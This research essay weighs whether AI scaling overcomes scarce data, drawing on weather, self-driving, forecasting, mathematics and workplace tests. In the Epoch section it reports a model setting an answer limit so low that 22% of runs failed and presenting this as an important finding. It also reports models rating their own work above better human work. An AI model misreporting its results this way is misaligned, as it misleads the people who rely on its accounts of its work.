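Weather, driving and world events are better tests of the small-data objection than low-frequency trading, where a few hundred noisy monthly returns are hardly enough to separate skill from luck. Rare cases matter in all three fields, and each produces enough scored results to compare AI systems with a strong baseline: physics-based models for weather, human drivers for driving, and expert forecasters for world events.

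### Removing the strongest storms

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to days or weeks. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a European reconstruction of decades of global weather.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used 37 years of ERA5 and FourCastNet, an early model that takes fairly little compute to train. From one copy of the data they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above on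 the five-point hurricane scale, and a quarter of the data overall. For comparison, they removed a random quarter from another copy but kept all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, while those trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day. Nearly every forecast from the first group took Lee's pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. In every forecast from the second group, Lee weakened at first and then barely strengthened, with its pressure staying above 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the second group predicted that it would weaken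 towards a strength found in that data.

This directly supports step 3 of lsusr's argument. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, on weaker tropical storms, and even on the paths of the strongest storms. Nobody could therefore have told from the usual scores that these networks would forecast a devastating storm as a moderate one.

The team also tried removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. These networks predicted that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. This was surprising because the input data show where a storm is, so a network could have learned that strong storms don't happen in that ocean.

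The networks could apply what they had learned to a new place, but not to a different kind of storm. Even the data without strong tropical cyclones contained many storms from cooler latitudes with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones.

The experiment used only one model at one size, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would extrapolate. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

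### Twice the local record in Dubai

In April 2024 the area around Dubai received an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. Two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was transfer between regions again, although it looks like extrapolation. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that produced as much rain or more. To test this explanation, the team continued GraphCast's training on altered data in which no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

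That is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned from other places. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data replaced the heavy storms with false examples, in which the conditions for very heavy rain produced only 30 millimetres. Any model that learned from those examples would have forecast less rain.

These models are held back by more than a lack of examples. The team picked the five heaviest rainfalls from storms like Dubai's between 2020 and 2023, each with 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a storm with 126. One cause is that training favours blurred forecasts. It penalises a network twice for predicting a heavy downpour slightly in the wrong place, once where the network predicted rain and once where the rain fell. Spreading the rain thinly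 over a wide area reduces the penalty. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. The storm was equally unprecedented in both forecasts, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

### Forecasting record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) made a broader comparison. It collected about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the record for a particular place and calendar month, and compared three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly more accurate over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin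 by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were loosely capped.

Judging forecasts only on days with extreme events can be misleading, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a market crash every week seems accurate if we check only the weeks with crashes. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also examining cases in which the forecast, rather than the observed weather, broke the record, and HRES still performed better.

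*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. The AI models in that comparison each give a single number, and their training rewards them for predicting the average. If temperatures of 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35°C. A model could therefore have learned the exact chance of 40°C and still never forecast it. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast can reach 40°C.

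The fairer comparison is between ensembles, which are sets of forecasts of how the weather could develop. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. One of their measures was the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

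| Measure on record heat | WeatherNext 2 (AI) | GenCast (AI) | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | – | 14% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 39–45% | 9–16% |
| Actual records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 0.97 | About 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.72 |

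These results largely answer the earlier study on heat, though they cover only one year and one variable. The AI models' advantage was smaller when the team checked the forecasts against weather stations, where 50 to 52% of records exceeded every AI forecast and 62 to 63% exceeded every physics forecast. When the team used ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble did better on some measures. Wessel and colleagues don't claim that the AI models can extrapolate without limit. The models may not have needed to extrapolate, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in many other places.

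### Ten megabytes of cyclones

AI models have long been better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go than how strong it will be. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model beat its conventional one on storm tracks in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same weakness in Google's FGN model, which gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 but underestimated their peak winds.

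*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on typhoons that abruptly changed direction. This failure belongs to the long tail of categories because a sudden turn is an unusual kind of path, not an extreme of strength.

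Google DeepMind has since made large gains on intensity by using a small specialist dataset. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained one network on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of records describing nearly 5,000 cyclones. The weather data is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds, but the cyclone records include them. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the network's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European Centre's physics ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, a gain that took about ten years with conventional models.

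The model, WeatherNext Cyclones, also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The team scored the forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. The best previous models scored just under 0.3, and WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5.

The network learned about the atmosphere mostly from ordinary weather data, of which it had two million times as much as cyclone data. Five thousand storms alone would have been very little to learn from. Training on the cyclone records also improved its long-range track forecasts. But those records included very strong storms, so its success doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

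DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well on live forecasts, made before anyone could know the outcome. The US National Hurricane Center found that in 2025 the model's average forecast had slightly smaller track errors at short range than the center's official forecasts. By September 2026, the model led all publicly available guidance on tracks for the season and was ahead of the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

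Researchers may also be able to create the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use gradient descent to find small changes to the weather before a real hurricane that would have made the storm far worse. They turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, but with a pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms could serve as training data, but they are only as realistic as the weather model that produces them.

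### Driving: rare for a person, common for a fleet

lsusr expected scaling to produce good self-driving cars because driving offers so much data. Its difficulty is mainly a long tail of categories, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each is rare for one driver, but a fleet can pool its experience.

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles, so an event that happens once in a million miles happens to them roughly once in a lifetime. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Its fleet would have met such an event about 271 times. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, the expected number is about three. For one that happens once in a billion miles, there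 is a 24% chance that the fleet has met it. More driving turns small-data problems into big-data problems, but there are always rarer events for which the fleet has little or no data.

The average results are very good. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

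Independent figures also show Waymo crashing less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The result was less favourable in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were nearly as large compared with new cars that had modern driver assistance.

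These averages are weaker evidence about rare situations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such crashes are common, so a fleet can greatly improve its average while still handling some unusual situations badly.

They also don't show how the cars compare with human drivers on the worst outcomes. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 271 million miles. Even a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of recording no deaths over that distance. A single software fault could also affect thousands of cars at once, so the harm from one failure may have a long tail that individual drivers' mistakes don't have.

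Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California's regulator intervened in November 2026, calling Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Construction zones are common, but their layouts vary enormously, and cones may direct drivers across painted lines that they would normally obey. A person who understands what the cones are for can usually manage an unfamiliar layout, but Waymo's cars evidently couldn't do so reliably enough, even after hundreds of millions of miles.

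Simulation is another way to get more rare cases. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a program that simulates whole streams of traffic and lets dangerous situations arise from them, instead of replaying scenarios that engineers listed in advance. The researchers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, a freely available driving system, and gave it perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects. In about 6,000 runs, it crashed on average once every 240 miles, compared with the study's figure of once every 540,000 miles for human drivers.

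The human figure comes from real roads, so the gap may be partly due to unrealistic traffic in the simulator. But the test shows how quickly a simulator can find failures that would be slow and dangerous to find on the road. Neither the test nor the crash statistics can show how much simulation contributed to Waymo's record, because Waymo's cars also benefit from real mileage, detailed maps and more sensors than a person has.

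### Forecasting events that happen once

Questions such as whether a particular government will fall by March have few close precedents. Language models can answer them using general knowledge of politics and recent news, so these questions are a good test of whether earlier learning can make up for missing examples.

Testing forecasts on past events is quick but unreliable, because a model may have read the outcome during training. Even a model trained before the event may find the answer by searching the web, on a page updated since. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. But as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, the questions had already been resolved when the system answered them, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results.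 A test on live questions covered only 64 prediction markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this problem by asking only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Some come from prediction markets and others from regularly updated datasets. The benchmark uses the Brier score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

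Models have caught up quickly. An early update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put GPT-4.5 at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. The institute's next report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably already reached parity.

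The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the people and the newest models have answered different questions, and comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes the use of this old baseline. The criticism is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company adds that superforecasters scored about 0.039 on market questions when the best AI scored 0.059. It also notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

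A model can score well on the market questions by repeating the current market price. Forecasters receive this price, and it is already a good prediction. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price. After correcting for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters.

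Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, suggest a small human lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI systems would have scored about 31 in July 2026, while top professionals scored 36. The AI figure is an extrapolation that adds nine months of progress to account for specialised software that helps a model find and combine evidence. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters, probably level on some kinds of question and behind on others.

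This counts against step 4, since nobody can train a model on many copies of a unique political event. It tells us much less about disasters. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the same for everyone, so only the second measures skill. For a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the probability tenfold but adds only 0.000081 to the expected score. A forecaster who calls the disaster impossible adds 0.000001. The gap of 0.017 between models and superforecasters is 17,000 times as large as the amount added by calling the disaster impossible.

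A logarithmic score, like a language model's loss, would give an infinite penalty to a forecast of "impossible" if the disaster happened. But among 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 90% chance that none of the disasters occurs. The questions therefore can't reliably separate good judgement about such risks from bad, in models or in people, and the trading fund's 240-month record has the same weakness. lsusr's claim that a few people can predict once-per-century events remains untested for the same reason.

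Weather researchers have a big advantage because they can test their forecasts against many rare events. Wessel and colleagues could compare forecast probabilities with about 796,000 cases of record heat in a single year. Many came from neighbouring places in the same heatwave, so they were far from independent, but there were enough to check whether probabilities in the tail were roughly right.

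### What made up for missing examples

| Field | Kind of difficulty | What made up for missing examples | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | Extreme magnitudes, plus some rare categories | Similar storms in other regions; large amounts of ordinary weather data | Storms stronger than any of their kind in the training data |
| Driving | Mostly rare categories | Experience pooled across a fleet; simulation, to an unknown extent | Construction zones on freeways |
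| World events | Few precedents, with bounded scores | General knowledge from text; market prices | Very unlikely disasters remain almost untested |

In the storm experiments, transfer worked when the training data contained the same physical process at the required strength somewhere in the world. Physics-based models can produce a Category 5 storm without any record of one, because their equations apply to storms of any strength. This supports lsusr's view that strong priors matter when examples are missing. But those priors came from centuries of physics, and the physics ensemble still missed more record heat than the AI ensembles did. A correction based on only two years of past forecasts removed most of those misses, although it then predicted too many records. So historical validation was useful even for rare events, once the model had the right structure.

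Under the broad version of the scaling hypothesis, developers may give networks some of that structure by training them on storms from a physics-based simulator. Sun and colleagues consider this remedy promising but warn that fitting synthetic storms into realistic global weather may be difficult. Developers can use traffic simulators in a similar way for driving, but with less certainty, because people's behaviour doesn't follow known equations. No comparably accurate simulator exists for wars or banking crises, so a model has to rely on what people have written about earlier ones.

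## Whether superintelligence needs human-like data efficiency

A superintelligence has to far exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system that was poor at predicting wars and banking crises could still qualify. In step 1 of the argument, lsusr says that general intelligence includes the ability to learn from small data. But a system might become superintelligent without much of that ability if its training covered so many tasks that it rarely had to learn a new one.

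### Paying for training once

Patel thinks that models learn far less efficiently than people, but argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training them is still worth the cost. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model's developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

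If teaching a skill costs F dollars and each use of it costs v, the average cost over n uses is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Suppose training a model costs $100 million, each use costs $1, and a person would charge $50 for the same job. The model becomes cheaper overall than hiring people after about two million uses. Over a billion uses, training adds only ten cents to the cost of each. If the job comes up only a thousand times, training adds $100,000 to each use. Developers can therefore afford to train very inefficiently for common tasks but not for rare ones, unless the model picks up the skill while training on something else.

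Some jobs involve more rare problems than others. Patel thinks even software engineers deal daily with problems quite unlike anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for these engineers will be higher in 2028 than when the essay appeared.

### Turning compute into data

Developers can generate examples of a skill as well as buy them. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to do this, because the model trains on its own successful attempts much as it trained on internet text. People don't have to write these attempts, so developers can use more compute to produce more training data wherever answers can be checked.

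This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a batch with no successes gives it nothing to imitate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^k. In a batch of a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in a million has a 0.1% chance.

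That is why developers also pay experts, whose worked examples raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. Patel recommends reading the job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data, to see how specific it is. The companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research.

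Patel also argues that data must be the main driver of progress because developers of open models stay within months of the leaders. A rival can train on a leading model's answers, but can't see its developer's unpublished training tricks. This is suggestive, but researchers also publish methods and change employers, which would help laggards catch up.

Step 2 of lsusr's argument, that gradient-trained systems rely on historical validation, also fails when a reliable checker is available. A proof checker is as reliable on new theorems as on old ones. A model that practises against it still learns by gradient descent, but its scores don't depend on the future resembling the past. The trading fund has no such checker, because it can't be certain that a strategy will survive the next crash until the crash happens.

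### Mathematics

Mathematics is the field where coverage and checkable practice are most likely to be able to replace fast learning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent results it lists include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

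There is little left to measure on problems with known answers. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the newsletter Latent Space noted that it scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI introduced that tier in July 2025.

The largest batch of new results came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000.

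Most of these results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which one might expect a computer to find by trying many cases. djbinder's figures for the 300 most-discussed problems are similar, with counterexamples making up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. One of them concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, ever-narrowing region, but six weeks before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its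 contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Roman Sauer, another mathematician, recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls those solutions "deeply creative" and recalls the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse again and again. Much of what human mathematicians do is find unexpected uses for old tricks, so the reuse doesn't make the results less impressive.

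These results refute the view that networks can only repeat what people already know. They also show that a system can surpass the best people in a demanding field without learning as efficiently as they do. But they don't refute the small-data objection, because mathematics has plenty of data. Every proved theorem is an example, and a model can practise on as many new statements as its developer can pay for. Even a new, unsolved problem usually resembles many solved ones. Epoch AI's collection of open problems is an extreme case, because it includes only unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution.

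Full solutions to 63% of 372 problems come to about 234, or 6% of the 4,000 that OpenAI posed. This is an excellent result in mathematics, because people and computers can check the proofs and discard the failures. Leech and colleagues count complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, for 42% of the results. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs from the release, and 14 others needed repairs. A doctor or a diplomat who was right 6% of the time would be useless unless somebody could identify the correct decisions.

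Being able to check an answer isn't always enough, though. Experiments can measure whether a new training method works, but in a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of the gain from a method people had invented.

### Ordinary work at Epoch

No program can check most office work the way a proof checker checks a proof. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that benchmarks tend to miss such work because researchers want to run them quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks that a program can grade. These tasks are also the easiest to train on. In that article, published in February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get models to do three parts of his job, which were rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and publishing an article on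 two websites. All three attempts failed. After about forty comments, the newsletter article still had so many mistakes that Ho would rather have started again.

Epoch then turned this into a larger test. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the work by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

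The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. These results were hard to predict from conventional benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it.

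A model can average 82% and still complete no tasks, because each task has several requirements that must all be met. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. To succeed on half of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement 93% of the time.

In some of the failures, the model seems not to have learned from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. Others were failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

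The models also rated their own output above better human work. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning in fields like this one, where no program can judge the work and developers may have to use a model instead. A model with this bias would reward the faults that training is supposed to remove.

The test has some limits as evidence that models learn poorly. Epoch's employees have had months of feedback from their colleagues, while a model gets only a set of files and instructions, so the people start with more relevant data. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, "none on any task" makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Anthropic's best average score rose by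 17 points in less than a month, so these failures may not last long.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed expects this sort of unevenness to persist even after AI systems take over AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he predicts that systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

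The argument begins with the claim that models become good at the tasks they are trained on, rather than drawing on a general ability that grows with each generation. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning tasks, where an engineer typically spends a week on an environment that fixes a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if reinforcement learning produced broad abilities, AI companies would have shown it by now.

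Companies lack the data that models would need to practise most tasks. The text of a program is the work itself, but most of what people have written about other jobs is description or advice. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second large round of investment). Training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude writes about persuasively but isn't very good at playing.

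Reed thinks better data efficiency wouldn't help, because no learner can use data that doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't supply the missing data either, because researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to the job itself. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-Bench. And some facts, such as what customers choose when offered a new product, don't exist until the customers choose. Reed concludes that superintelligence is possible, but only after companies use AI throughout the economy and collect data as they do.

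The step about data efficiency is the weakest. Somebody raising a Series B for the first time also has no record of earlier attempts, and learns during the negotiations. Suppose each negotiation takes a month and a developer can take part in 100 at once. A system that needs 20,000 negotiations to become good would take almost 17 years, while one that needs 20 would take a month. Data efficiency matters most when a learner has to get its data from the real world, because it determines how long learning takes.

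Reed considers a version of this reply, in which researchers build an excellent learning algorithm in the data centre and then release it to learn on the job. He doubts that they could judge such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems. But TabPFN learned to handle real tables by training almost entirely on synthetic ones. Its developers did design the synthetic tables to resemble real ones, so the training relied on some information about the world, though far less than deployment across the economy would provide. Simulating customers would also be much harder than generating tables.

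A commenter on Reed's essay raises two other objections. The first is that generalisation can arrive suddenly, as in grokking, instead of growing smoothly with data. If broad skills emerged this way, piecemeal training might seem to produce only narrow skills until it passed some unknown threshold. The commenter also expects companies to start with industries where deployment is easy, perhaps online software, and to get enough data there for models to generalise to harder industries. This objection accepts that deployment is necessary and disputes only how slow it would be.

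Piecemeal training may also be cheaper than Reed implies when he asks whether people will be solving week-long problems "all the way into the singularity". Building a million environments at a week each would take about 20,000 engineer-years, or $10 billion at $500,000 a year. Patel expects the industry that supplies expert data and environments to earn more than that annually before long. But engineers can build environments only for tasks that someone already knows how to specify and score, so this estimate doesn't answer Reed's point about customers.

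The mathematics results that followed Reed's May 2026 argument fit it well, since a proof, like a program, is itself a text. Forecasting fits less well, because the best AI systems are close to the best people on ForecastBench's live questions, which are scored against real events rather than a developer's own tests.

### Many fields or nearly all

Showing that AI is superhuman in many fields takes different evidence from showing that it is superintelligent in nearly all of them. AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics establish that it surpasses the best people in one large field. FrontierMath adds little to this evidence, because people already knew the answers to its problems. AI's strength in mathematics has not spread far yet. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some once mathematicians understand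 the ideas.

Even the strongest models are uneven within computing. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He answers "almost", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This supports broad, often expert ability, but Mollick's standard is far below superintelligence, since it compares the model with most experts rather than the best and leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Epoch's staff tasks fall within this narrower range,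 so the failures there count directly against "nearly all", even for computer work.

How close a system can get to covering "nearly all" tasks depends partly on whether one counts kinds of task or individual tasks. Suppose there are a million kinds of task and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The 10,000 most common kinds would then make up 68% of the tasks people do. A system that mastered only those would outperform people on two thirds of the world's work but be unable to do 99% of the kinds. Mastering ten times as many kinds would raise its share of the work to 84%, and covering the remaining 16% would take another tenfold increase.

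Real skills overlap, so covering all the tasks takes less training than this calculation implies. A trick from one branch of mathematics can solve a problem in another, and a model that can program needs less practice to analyse data. But the calculation also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and new ones keep appearing. When a bank invents a new kind of loan or an army meets a new weapon, there are no past cases to train a model on. Like the people involved, the model has to learn from the first few cases, and its training on other tasks helps only as far as it carries over.

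## What the record of scaling shows since 2020

AI systems can do far more than they could in 2020, but that supports the scaling hypothesis only if scale is the reason. Researchers improved their methods and data while training runs grew, so comparing old models with new ones doesn't show which change caused the improvement. A good test needs a prediction made before the result, a measure that stays the same from year to year, and a way to separate the effect of scale from the effects of better methods and data. No evidence published since 2020 fully meets all three conditions.

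The forecasts from 2020 and 2021 are mostly too vague to score. Gwern couldn't say what larger networks would learn to do. lsusr expected that scaling would not solve the small-data problem, while the first commenter on lsusr's post expected very large networks to solve it. Waymo's low crash rate fits lsusr's forecast of good self-driving cars, but believers in scaling expected those too, so it isn't evidence for either side.

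The most precise forecast came from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who found that a language model's loss fell as a power of the compute used to train it. Researchers can test their formula by comparing the loss it predicts with the loss of later models. But it predicts only loss, and the two sides disagree about abilities.

### A sudden fall in loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

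At a loss of 0.9, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%. Lowering the loss by 0.022 raises that probability to just under 42%, and lowering the loss by 0.156 raises it to about 48%. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce this pattern. If compute grows fourfold every year, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that each year's fall in loss is about 22% smaller than the previous year's. Either OpenAI increased its compute unusually fast or something else must have changed. Raschka reads the figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of scale from the effects of better methods and data.

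One possible explanation is a burst of new methods, perhaps because AI tools made research faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane one, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements that it couldn't yet use. OpenAI then fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and trained a few successively larger models with computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is true, but thinks it should be the default and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

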